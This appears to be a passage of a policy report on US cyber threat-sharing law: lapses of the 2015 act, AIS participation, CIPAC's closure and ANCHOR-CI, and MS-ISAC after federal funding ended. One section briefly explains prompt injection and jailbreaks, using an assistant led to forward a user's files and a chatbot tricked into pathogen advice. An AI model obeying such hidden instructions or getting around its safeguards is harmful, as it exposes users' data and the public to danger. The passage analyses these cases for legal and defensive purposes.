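Daniel does think the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. This fits the inequality, since a newcomer still has to pay for legal advice and technical connections, and may not bother if the protection could expire in ten weeks. The effect would be very hard to detect because no one counts the companies that never joined.

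He was most confident about changes unrelated to liability. CISA was sending out fewer alerts, and NIST, the standards agency that adds context to published vulnerabilities, was now doing so for only some of them. He blamed cuts in staff and funding. In his account, the government's own output shrank more visibly than companies' willingness to share.

### The decline of automated sharing while the law was in force

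AIS had shrunk sharply before the law first lapsed. Yearly figures from DHS OIG separate the federal agencies from the companies and other participants that the safe harbor was meant to reassure:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 45 | 223 |
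| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

The volume of threat information shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, a figure that FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also reports from an earlier audit. That number is almost useless as evidence about legal protection. The federal agency that stopped contributing in 2022 had supplied about 9 million items, nearly all of the drop from 2021. Protection from customers' lawsuits is not why federal agencies share, so a safe harbor could not have kept that agency contributing. The rebound in 2024 is just as misleading, because most of it came from a cybersecurity platform company passing on its clients' data.

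The last column is more useful. It shows that the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 to 71 in three years. The auditors blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants that supply data, according to The Record. An earlier audit by DHS OIG (2022) suggests another cause. It found that CISA had made only limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, when AIS was at its busiest. Members who receive millions of indicators of little use still get a low R. That explanation is plausible, but so few participants responded to the auditors that nobody can say with much confidence why the others left.

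GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the most favorable official assessment of the law. It concludes that the law "positively contributed" to sharing between federal agencies and others, and that before it, organizations outside the federal government had no readily available method of sharing threat information. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the ISACs, which had been operating since around the turn of the century. And much of the evidence GAO cites shows only that agencies complied with the law by writing the procedures Congress asked for and removing personal data, not that the warnings they shared were useful.

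AIS is also only one channel. People shared threat information by email, in written reports and in person throughout 2023 and 2024, and IC OIG found that sharing improved over those two years. The AIS figures exclude company-to-company exchanges, where the antitrust and liability protections matter most. The decline of AIS therefore can't show how many companies would have shared through other channels without legal protection.

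### AI findings under the 2015 definitions

The 2015 law doesn't specifically mention AI, but that alone doesn't exclude it, because AI models run on information systems and their flaws can be vulnerabilities like any others. In January 2025, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, named after its program for working with companies on cyber defense. The playbook describes the law's protections and invites AI developers and businesses that use AI to voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. CISA can't widen the law by publishing a playbook, so each report still has to meet the definition Congress wrote.

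The table applies that definition to five things an AI developer might learn. A court could interpret the definition differently, especially in the doubtful cases.

| Finding | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of logins with stolen AI access keys | Covered | It describes a way of defeating a security control |
| A prompt-injection flaw | Covered | It is a vulnerability that can expose a user's data |
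| A jailbreak | Doubtful | It depends on what the safeguard was protecting |
| A banned account's methods | Covered for hacking, mostly outside for other harms | Only an attack on an information system counts as a threat |
| A test result on biological weapons | Outside | It describes neither an attack on a computer nor a flaw in one |

The first two fit both the playbook's subject and the statute. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. An assistant that reads the email might then forward its user's private files to the attacker. The developer can describe the flaw and the hidden text without naming the victim, so the duty to remove personal information is easy to meet.

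Jailbreaks are harder to classify. If a jailbreak gets a coding assistant to reveal another customer's files, it defeats a control that protects data, so a report of it should qualify. The answer is less clear if a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, because that safeguard protects the public. The computer works as before, no data leaks, and the user may have done nothing to the system beyond breaking the terms of service, which Congress excluded. A developer could argue that getting around a safeguard damages the "integrity" of the system, because it makes the software do what its owner forbade. That argument is reasonable but untested in court, so a cautious lawyer would be reluctant to rely on it.

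Daniel takes a similar view of AI findings in general. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from an update. His example was the distillation attack, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. He suggests renewing the law unchanged for a medium term to give Congress time to write new definitions.

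Doubt about legal coverage hasn't stopped the largest developers from sharing safety information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum exchanged jailbreaks under an agreement that remained in effect throughout the law's six-week lapse. The Forum hasn't said when the exchanges took place, so it's unclear whether members paused them in October 2025.

Whether the 2015 law covers information about a banned account depends on what the account was used for. A developer could share the methods of the ShinyHunters affiliates, such as searching apps for access keys, as indicators. It would have to leave out a suspect's name unless the name was directly related to the threat. Findings about a propaganda campaign or a romance scam don't count as indicators, because neither spreading propaganda nor tricking someone into sending money defeats a security control. Besides protecting companies from lawsuits,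 Congress let them share indicators despite any other law. That includes federal privacy law, which restricts what some online services may disclose about their users' messages and may apply to chatbots. A developer whose finding isn't an indicator has to look for a narrower exception, such as the one for emergencies that threaten someone's life.

A result showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon is among the most important things a developer could report, but the 2015 law does not protect developers who share it. The statute mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which officials may use an indicator they already have. Even a result about hacking may not qualify. The law covers the two software vulnerabilities that came out of OpenAI's tests of Astra, but probably not OpenAI's conclusion about Astra's general hacking ability, which described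 a tool that someone might use in an attack.

The 2015 law protects most vulnerability findings, some misuse findings and hardly any dangerous-capability findings. When it lapses, developers mainly lose protection for the findings that most resemble ordinary cybersecurity, because the law gave the others little protection.

Congress could extend the law's definitions to cover AI capability results, but not all of the law's protections would suit them. Shielding a developer from lawsuits over a biological test result seems sensible. Barring the government from using that result to regulate the developer is much harder to defend, because officials might learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to act on the report. Software flaws rarely create this conflict because the company and the government both want them fixed, whereas a company may want to sell a dangerous model.

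### Protection for researchers who test models

People in AI policy also use "safe harbor" to mean protection for outside researchers who test a company's models, which the 2015 law doesn't provide. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a researcher often tests a model and then reports the result.

The 2015 law can protect a researcher who reports a flaw in an AI system, since it counts individuals as private entities, but it doesn't protect the testing that finds the flaw. If she tests an AI email assistant for prompt injection by sending it messages with malicious instructions, the company could close her account for breaking its terms or sue her for breach of contract. She might also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors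 not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't clear that it covers someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers or advice on poisons.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers fill this gap themselves by making two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The second may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

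Unlike the 2015 law, such promises come from the company whose product is under test, so they don't depend on Congress and didn't lapse in 2025. But they can't bind a prosecutor or another company, and a developer that dislikes what researchers find can rewrite its terms for the next round of tests. A researcher who relies on such a promise therefore risks the developer withdrawing, much as those who share information with a government partner risk the government withdrawing.

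## Protected meetings: the end of the infrastructure advisory councils

The 2015 sharing law covers technical details, such as a software flaw or an address that attackers use. Infrastructure companies also need to discuss problems it doesn't cover. Suppose a port operator admits to officials that it couldn't load ships for three days if its telephone company's network failed. That is neither a cyber threat indicator nor a defensive measure, but the telephone company, the power company and several agencies all need to hear it, preferably together. From 2006 until March 2025, companies had such conversations under CIPAC, the framework DHS ran for closed meetings between industry and government.

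A former DHS official quoted in CyberScoop's *Sources* said that the 2015 law covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government, whereas CIPAC allowed a company to speak to many agencies and companies at once. The law also protects companies that share with each other. But it protects a company from lawsuits over what it tells the federal government only if the company uses DHS's own process, which doesn't include speaking at a meeting.

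### Why the meetings were closed

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) sets rules for groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies. A committee needs a charter and a balanced membership, and it must announce its meetings, hold them in public and release its papers. These rules make it harder for an industry to shape policy in secret.

They also make it hard to discuss how someone might black out a city. A committee can close a meeting for certain reasons, but it must give 15 days' notice, which is far too slow during an attack. Companies also worried that someone would sue to open a closed meeting, according to DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the notice that created CIPAC. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act allows the Secretary to exempt a committee from FACA altogether. DHS had turned down many requests to use that power, partly out of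 respect for open government, before using it for CIPAC.

CIPAC was only partly secret. Under DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), each council had to publish its membership, a federal compliance official attended every meeting, and participants could not use the meetings to seek contracts. Participants needed written permission to tell the press what they had heard. People could still request the records, and having state officials in the room added to the risk of disclosure. CISA (2024) warned that some states' public records laws don't explicitly protect infrastructure information, so a state might release a document that federal law would let CISA withhold.

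In the hypothetical hospital case, the developer stops sharing once the chance of public disclosure passes 9%. Disclosure is certain in an open meeting, so a sensible company would not speak there. It would talk privately to one agency or say nothing, and either way the other companies would learn less.

### What a company lawyer could approve

Companies could still legally talk to the government after CIPAC ended. Under CISA's guidance, a meeting needed CIPAC if companies and officials were working towards agreed recommendations, but not if one side was only informing the other. The table applies that rule to requests that a company's lawyer might receive.

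| Request | With CIPAC | Without CIPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Attend an official briefing on a new threat | Yes | Yes, because listening isn't advising |
| Meet other companies with no officials present | Yes, within antitrust law | The same |
| Tell one agency about a weakness in the company's own network | Yes, with the material marked as confidential | The same |
| Work out joint recommendations with rivals and officials, using real weaknesses as examples | Yes, in a closed meeting | Only in public, or after a slow and contestable closure |
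| Join a group call with officials during an attack | Yes, an agency could form an emergency group | Yes for exchanging facts, but risky if officials want the group's advice |

A lawyer's answer changes in the last two rows. A briefing can also drift into a discussion where an official asks everyone what the government should do next, and a cautious lawyer may keep the client out of the briefing for that reason.

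### The closures of early 2025

DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, eighteen months before its charter was due to expire. The previous Secretary had renewed the charter for two years in September 2024. In its notice, DHS said only that closing CIPAC and seven other bodies was in the department's best interest. DHS was acting on an executive order that gave the president's advisers 30 days to list unnecessary committees. The savings must have been small, since CIPAC needed five or more full-time staff and about $1.1 million a year in operating costs, according to its 2022 charter.

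The same notice ended the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which DHS had established in April 2024 to advise it on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its members included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, alongside infrastructure executives, academics and public officials. In November 2024, DHS published a voluntary framework that the board had helped to develop, with recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators. One recommendation was that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.

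The board gave general advice and wasn't a channel for reporting particular findings, so closing it probably stopped few, if any, reports. But AI executives lost a regular meeting with the heads of infrastructure companies such as Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, less than a year after it began.

DHS had already dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. This panel of officials and private experts investigated major cyberattacks and published what had gone wrong. The board was partway through an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into US telephone companies. It couldn't compel anyone to testify, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Any company that had already given evidence had taken on the burden of sharing, and the dismissals left it without the report it might have expected in return. That loss of R gives companies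 a reason to be less forthcoming with the next inquiry.

### Sixteen months without a council

A regular call among the infrastructure sectors that had grown out of CIPAC still took place as scheduled soon after the closure, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust*. An industry source told Axios that CISA hoped to have a replacement for CIPAC within the next quarter. CISA said that the sector coordinating councils, the industry half of CIPAC, would continue their work. Companies had never needed CIPAC to meet without officials, but they had lost the legal means to meet with the government and give it joint advice.

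Industry witnesses warned Congress about this within days of the notice. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric companies, said CIPAC gave "extraordinary protections" to work between industry and government, according to CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel*. Ari Schwartz, speaking for a coalition of cybersecurity companies, agreed that the government had too many advisory committees but said of CIPAC that "we get more information from the government because it exists". Most complaints about the closure were about companies sharing less with officials, whereas Schwartz was describing the information companies would no longer get from the government.

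Besides these predictions, there is some evidence of what companies then did. FDD reports that the oil and natural gas sector stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group until DHS could restore legal protections. Representatives of several industries told reporters that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is better evidence than anything from the lapses of the 2015 sharing law, when the head of one sharing group saw little change.

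The evidence still has weaknesses. Nobody has said how many findings the oil and gas companies held back or whether anyone came to harm as a result. The companies wanted DHS to restore the protections, and withholding information was a way to press for that. CISA was also losing staff over the same months. By May 2026, an industry source said the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Those cuts may have caused some of the silence that people blamed on CIPAC's closure.

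Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, told Axios that CIPAC's structure was fundamentally flawed. He was happy for the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to take down old structures to build better ones, because "what we are doing is not working at all". That is a fair argument for replacing CIPAC, but it doesn't explain why DHS closed it before a replacement was ready. In January 2026, an electricity industry witness told Congress that the replacement was ready to publish. DHS then took more than five months to publish it, a delay that Smart Cities Dive attributes to turmoil in the department's leadership.

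### ANCHOR-CI

DHS established the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026. It provides for four types of council:

- **Sector councils** cover a single sector, such as energy or water, and largely continue CIPAC's.
- **Cross-sector councils** deal with threats and dependencies that affect several sectors.
- **Industry councils** are for industries that serve many sectors without belonging neatly to one.
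- **Regional councils** bring together companies and governments in one part of the country.

The Secretary used the same departmental power as before to exempt the councils from FACA, so they can meet in private. CIPAC was exempt from FACA throughout its existence, though CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents the way meetings are exempt as a key difference between CIPAC and its replacement.

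| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from open-meeting rules | Yes | Yes |
| Records subject to freedom of information requests | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses industry members | Mostly the companies in each sector | CISA's director approves, adds and removes them |
| Meeting and ethics rules | In the charter | Mostly left to later documents |
| Protection from lawsuits | No clause in the 2022 charter | None |
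| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |

The biggest change is who chooses the members. Under CIPAC, companies in each sector organized their own council, and each member organization picked its representative. Federal agencies can now recommend members, but CISA's director makes the final decision. FDD thinks this could help CISA bring people together faster as threats emerge. It might, although the 2022 charter already let an agency set up an emergency working group and choose its members.

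The stronger argument for the change is that companies already on a council had little reason to admit newcomers. A former CISA official writes in CyberScoop that each sector's own rules made it hard for new members to join. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* adds that cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology companies often had no natural place under CIPAC. Its author, Kelly Rae Murray, runs a nonprofit that promotes work across sectors, so she has an interest in that conclusion, but the point is reasonable.

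However, a company may be less frank in front of an agency that can remove it from the council. Criticizing CISA's response to an attack, for example, now carries a small risk of removal. CISA could reduce that risk by publishing its membership criteria and explaining its decisions, as FDD recommends.

**Openness.** Before the launch, the former DHS official expected ANCHOR-CI to give DHS more freedom to open meetings or release transcripts. An official could also open a CIPAC meeting, but only after consulting the leaders of the participating councils. ANCHOR-CI's founding notice left out most of its procedures, so companies couldn't tell from it whether DHS would have to consult them in a similar way. The regional councils may also increase the risk of disclosure because they give a larger role to state and local officials, some of whom work under weak confidentiality laws.

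Smart Cities Dive and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* report that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, but FDD says that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections. CIPAC's documents suggest that those protections were weaker than people remember. The 2022 charter contains no clause on lawsuits or antitrust. Under it, participants were to mark any material that another law protected, such as trade secrets or cyber threat indicators, and to follow that law. The protection probably came from those other laws and from the meetings being closed.

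If that's right, ANCHOR-CI gives companies about as much legal protection as CIPAC did. But a company decides whether to share based on what its lawyers believe L to be, and executives who thought CIPAC protected them may say less after reading that it's gone, even if the law hasn't changed. The former DHS official called CIPAC's protection "very understood and very counted-on", and Errol Weiss of the health sector's ISAC says industry leaders relied on it to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

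Jennifer Lyn Walker of the water sector's ISAC was also concerned about ANCHOR-CI's limited term. CIPAC also had two-year terms, but it was renewed for nearly two decades. ANCHOR-CI's more serious weakness is that it exists at the Secretary's discretion, as CIPAC did. A later Secretary could end it as quickly as Noem ended CIPAC, unless Congress writes the councils into law.

In September 2026, CISA was still setting up ANCHOR-CI and preparing to hire about 250 people (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In November, its acting director, Nick Andersen, said CISA had picked about 100 companies for direct talks by comparing a list of those most vital to the country with intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). Talks with individual companies don't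 need a council and may well produce franker answers, but the other companies learn only what CISA chooses to pass on.

**AI developers.** AI developers could join ANCHOR-CI, but DHS doesn't appear to have reserved seats for them. An industry council might suit companies whose models run in hospitals, banks and power companies. The former CISA official suggests that a cross-sector council could cover AI threats. The planned AI-ISAC wouldn't fill this gap, because a center for exchanging warnings doesn't by itself give companies a protected way to advise the government together.

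### What industry built for itself

While DHS worked on its replacement, some of the largest infrastructure companies set up their own. Nine of them, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) in February 2026. They based it on a group that had brought three sectors together for more than a decade, so they could build on existing trust. By late September it had nearly fifty companies in six sectors, according to Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026). Its plans include studying the cyber risks that large language models create and making open-source software safer.

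Among AI developers, ACI lists the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Amazon as information technology members, but not those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Murray's nonprofit, the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, is open to a wider range of members, including technology providers, academics and government agencies. ACI says it will share its lessons with operators of all sizes, but its members are mostly very large companies, and a small water utility would depend on their goodwill.

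Brian Harrell's point that industry groups lack government intelligence applies to ACI. Under CIPAC's charter, agencies worked to ensure that each council had enough members with security clearances, some top-secret, to receive classified warnings and act on them. A private alliance can't grant clearances or require an intelligence agency to brief it. Its members can share what officials tell them individually only with the officials' permission.

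His point about antitrust immunity is weaker as a comparison with CIPAC, because CIPAC's 2022 charter didn't offer immunity either. ACI's members can use the 2015 law's antitrust exemption when they exchange threat indicators, but it wouldn't cover everything they might want to do. For example, if rival banks agreed not to buy an AI model because they thought it unsafe, its developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

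ACI can freely meet in private and lobby officials. But if an agency began asking it for joint advice at regular meetings, FACA's open-meeting rules could apply to those meetings. ACI's members would then need an exemption, which only the government can grant.

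## Continuity: an information-sharing center after federal funding ends

Institutional continuity is the survival of the staff, contacts, data and routines that make an information-sharing body useful. Without it, a company can have legal protection and a private place to share information but be dealing with an official who started last month and has no analysts. A center can lose continuity while keeping its name and legal status if its experienced analysts leave. Continuity can also survive a move to another organization if the team carries on almost unchanged.

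Experienced analysts can tell a new kind of attack from a faulty sensor. Their warnings arrive too late unless they have contacts, such as the person who answers the phone at night at a county hospital. Old data lets them see that this week's attack resembles one from last year. With routines such as a standing call on election day, nobody has to work out a procedure during an emergency.

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, lost all its federal funding in 2025 and kept operating. Its members are mostly small public bodies, very different from frontier AI developers, but few sharing centers have such a detailed record of what happens after government funding ends.

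### How the money ran out

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, runs MS-ISAC. MS-ISAC dates from the early 2000s and began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). That money made membership free for any state agency, town, school district or public hospital. MS-ISAC sent members warnings, ran a round-the-clock operations center and helped them recover from attacks.

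On March 6, 2025, after twenty years of this support, the federal government canceled funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis, incident response and training, according to CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025). The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) puts the cut at $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, while StateScoop puts it at about $8.5 million. The figures may differ because CISA's $10 million figure also covered a sister center for elections.

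CIS used its own money to continue the canceled services. The rest of the federal agreement paid for some network sensors, a service that blocks malicious websites, and security advisories. CIS opened paid membership in June, and the agreement ended on September 30. CISA (2025) accurately called this the agreement's "planned end", but after two decades of federal support, members had good reason to expect another agreement.

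Members had almost seven months between the first cut and the last federal payment, whereas DHS closed CIPAC without notice. That still wasn't enough time for many states, which had already set their budgets for the year when CIS announced the fees, so CIS kept serving governments that hadn't paid. "We have not turned anything off," its president, John Gilligan, said late in 2025, according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?* CIS didn't begin removing nonpaying governments until around May 2026, starting with those that used few of its services.

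### Who left, and why

On the day federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). They included 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually. Another 2,895 local bodies belonged through statewide memberships that fifteen states had bought. By November, sixteen states had bought them, so statewide membership, at least, was holding steady.

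CIS presents the same numbers as growth. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (2026), Carlos Kizzee, the CIS executive responsible for MS-ISAC's strategy, celebrated passing 5,000 members "under the new member-funded model". That is a fair milestone for a subscription service that started from zero, though a county that lost its free membership would see it differently.

States gave different reasons for leaving. Washington cited a budget deficit, and its departure left nearly 500 local bodies without what a state spokesperson called "a shared operating picture". However, the Secretary of State had agreed to pay for the election offices in all 39 counties, according to Shoreline Area News' *Washington State counties join multi-state information sharing & analysis center* (2025). Kentucky reviewed its own security programs and concluded that membership wasn't "an effective return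 on investment". Colorado and Michigan also left. Virginia was negotiating a smaller agreement, and Connecticut had found the money but wasn't sure it could do so again.

Kentucky's answer has some merit. A state with a capable security team may get little from MS-ISAC that it can't produce or buy, and while membership was free, members never had to ask whether the service was worth its cost. But many small jurisdictions left or never signed up because they couldn't pay. Paul Lux, who runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, told Governing that finding an extra $1,000 is "nearly impossible" for some jurisdictions. CIS offers free or discounted membership to governments with budgets below $25 million. Of the 1,592 in that group in June, 254 were getting help.

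Federal policy also stopped some governments from paying. CISA had pointed to a federal cybersecurity grant program as part of its new support for states and localities. But in August 2025, DHS barred recipients from spending those grants on MS-ISAC services. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps administer the grants, relaxed the ban on June 16, 2026, as StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services* reports. FEMA let governments use the grants to buy individual services but not membership, because it couldn't tell whether a fee covering many services was reasonable. CIS later announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the grants could pay for membership too.

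For at least ten months, a town with a federal cybersecurity grant couldn't use it to stay in MS-ISAC, which the federal government had just stopped funding. Some of the 70% fall in membership reflects that rule rather than members' judgment of MS-ISAC's value.

### Thirty percent of members, nine percent of pairs

If a sharing group's value comes from the connections between its members, the loss looks much larger than 70%. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and each pair could in principle exchange something useful.

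| | Before | Mid-June 2026 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18,574 | 5,618 | 30% |
| Possible pairs | 172.5 million | 15.8 million | 9% |
| Intrusion sensors | More than 1,100 | Nearly 1,100 | Almost all |

In a large group, the share of pairs left is roughly the square of the share of members left. A group that keeps 30% of its members keeps about 9% of its pairs, and one that keeps half its members keeps about a quarter of its pairs.

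But the pair count gives every pair equal value, which is wrong here. A library system in Oregon and a police department in Maine will probably never communicate directly. Each sends its information to MS-ISAC, whose analysts send alerts to all members. How much information reaches the analysts and how many members receive the alerts therefore matter more than the number of pairs.

If MS-ISAC still collected 95% of the information it used to but sent its alerts to only 30% as many members, about 29% of the earlier deliveries (0.95 × 0.30) would still take place. If collection had also fallen to 30%, the figure would be 9%. Members that stayed would get 95% of what they had before, while those that left would get almost nothing.

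The 95% is invented, but the sensor figures suggest it's about right. In June 2026, MS-ISAC was collecting data from roughly 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, with only "slight dips" as members canceled. The best contributors seem to have stayed, which makes sense because members had bought about 900 of the sensors themselves, and a government that has already paid for a sensor is more likely to pay for membership.

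Many of the 18,574 members may also have made little use of their membership. Just over 7,500 organizations subscribed to MS-ISAC's automated threat feeds, according to CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. But GovTech reports that 78% of the counties that answered a survey by their national association used MS-ISAC in some capacity. Counties that answer a cybersecurity survey are probably more interested in the subject than average, so the share among all counties may be lower.

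Statewide memberships are a reason to be less optimistic. They make more than 25,000 local bodies eligible to join at their state's expense, according to CIS's *Standing Strong Together*, yet only 2,895, about one in nine, belonged this way in June. Price can't be what kept the rest out. Some may not know that their state has paid, and some have no security staff to read the alerts. CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* says that these memberships protect communities with 38% of the US population, but that figure counts everyone who could get the warnings, a much larger group than those who do.

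The members that left probably had the least information to share and the most to gain from membership. If so, MS-ISAC still has almost as much information about attacks, but far fewer organizations can use it. Its analysts could still receive an AI developer's warning about criminals targeting public hospitals, but the warning would reach fewer hospitals.

Former members can still attend events and keep in touch with other governments through a free program called MS-ISAC Connect. CIS also publishes security advisories, typically within 72 hours of sending them to members, and public versions of its analysis about two weeks later. A two-week delay is fine for learning how a criminal group works, but too long for a town that already has the group in its network.

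### Threat data and joint work with CISA

CIS says the cuts' effect on its threat intelligence was "minimal overall" and in some respects positive. It was writing for governments it wanted as paying members, so it had a strong incentive to reassure them. It acknowledges that staff reductions hurt its analysis at first, but says automation and a lighter federal workload have since made up for them.

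The most convincing part of MS-ISAC's case concerns federal data. In 2024, before any cuts, its analysts reviewed their sources and found that federal ones supplied over 35% of incoming data. On average, less than 2% of that federal data was both unique and shareable. The analysts dropped several federal sources because their contents were stale or copied from elsewhere. Although federal money clearly mattered to MS-ISAC, much of the data the government provided did not. Gilligan also said in late 2025 that the government was still sharing its threat data.

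Joint work declined more. MS-ISAC's analysts used to help CISA and the FBI write intelligence reports, and CIS says most of the threat intelligence CISA sent to state and local governments originally came from MS-ISAC's data. Since early 2025, requests for help with the reports have "dropped off almost entirely". CISA promised in September 2025 to keep collaborating on joint products, but CIS describes no recovery.

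CIS considers the change a benefit because its analysts now have time for their own reports. That is true for paying members, but a town that can't afford membership might once have received much the same analysis free from CISA, and is now less likely to get it from either organization.

The Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a yearly survey in which state and local governments assess their own defenses, may also lose much of its value. CISA owns the review and CIS administers it. FEMA used to require the review for several grants, but it dropped the requirement in June 2026, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026). If only the most motivated governments keep taking part, officials will find it hard to tell whether local defenses got better or worse after the cuts.

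MS-ISAC has kept some of its contacts surprisingly well. Its 2026 summit drew 746 registrants from all 50 states, though fewer than half of the states were paying members. An interim governance board also gives members a say in the center's direction.

### The elections center

The Elections Infrastructure ISAC (EI-ISAC) shows that an information-sharing center can continue in name after much of its work ends. CIS launched it in 2018 to warn election officials about hacking and physical threats, and makers of voting systems also took part. In a March 4, 2025 letter to Representative Joseph Morelle, CISA (2025) said it had ended funding for several of the center's activities but that CIS was free to run the center without federal money. CISA had also paused all its own election security work during an internal review. It had placed on leave more than a dozen staff who had worked on elections,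 according to SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Two Cybersecurity Efforts, Including One for Elections*.

CIS announced that it was no longer supporting EI-ISAC. EI-ISAC has since returned as a benefit for election offices that join MS-ISAC, according to CIS's *Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. Those offices receive weekly updates, election threat alerts and briefings. About 500 offices had signed up by late 2025.

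Election officials lost the live video call they had shared on election day. In 2024, officials across the country used it to report threats as they saw them. Maine's cybersecurity director learned of harmful websites in time to block them before they could attack the state's election systems. The call ran on a platform that DHS had supplied under the funding agreement. When Maine held a statewide vote in November 2025, there was no call, and EI-ISAC instead sent out a report every two hours.

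Those reports came from a center with the same name and parent organization, but they couldn't replace the call. If an official saw an attack at 9:05, colleagues elsewhere might not read about it until 11:00, and they had no shared place to ask her questions. Maine's Secretary of State, Shenna Bellows, who once chaired EI-ISAC's executive committee, said the government had "pulled the rug out from under" election officials. She didn't identify an attack in 2025 that the call would have stopped.

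### CISA's own services as a replacement

CISA argues that state and local governments don't need an intermediary. Under its new model, they can get free scans for weaknesses, phishing tests and help after an attack directly from the agency. They can also get in-person advice from regional staff and join CISA's "bi-monthly" calls on current threats. Nick Andersen, who then led its cybersecurity division, said this would put power "directly into the hands" of state and local partners.

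The services are useful, and a town that gets them all free may well be better off than one that only skims MS-ISAC's alerts. But they mostly serve a different purpose. A scan can show that a town's server has a known weakness, whereas MS-ISAC could warn the town that someone had used the same weakness against a neighboring county that morning. The "bi-monthly" calls are closer to what MS-ISAC provided, but they are slower than alerts, whether they happen twice a month or every two months.

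CISA did not say in its announcement how many governments used these services or how many it expected to start using them. Asked about MS-ISAC in 2026, a CISA official told Cybersecurity Dive only that the agency regularly gives its partners timely intelligence and free tools. CISA's claim to have replaced the center is hard to believe without a count of the former MS-ISAC members that now rely on the agency. Gary Coverdale, the security chief of Santa Barbara County in California, predicted that small agencies would go without, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center*.

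In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to restore federal support for MS-ISAC by giving it $50 million a year. If $10 million was about half of the center's old budget, that amount would be about two and a half times what it used to spend.

### Centers that members always paid for

Most ISACs never offered free membership on this scale. Centers for industries such as finance and information technology rely largely on dues, so the government can't close them by ending a grant. The Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources* points out that MS-ISAC depended on federal money because its members, unlike banks or software companies, can't raise their prices to cover new security costs.

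Dues suit companies that can afford them and can see the benefit. Charging dues also lets a center see whether its members value the work, which MS-ISAC couldn't easily learn while membership was free. But dues don't end free riding. A center that depends on them will also naturally look after the members who pay, and it is easier to collect money from a large city than from a village.

The center also depends on its paying members to renew. Before 2025, one federal decision could cut MS-ISAC's budget in half. Now thousands of governments decide separately whether to renew, so no single decision could do that, but any of them might leave when its own budget is tight.

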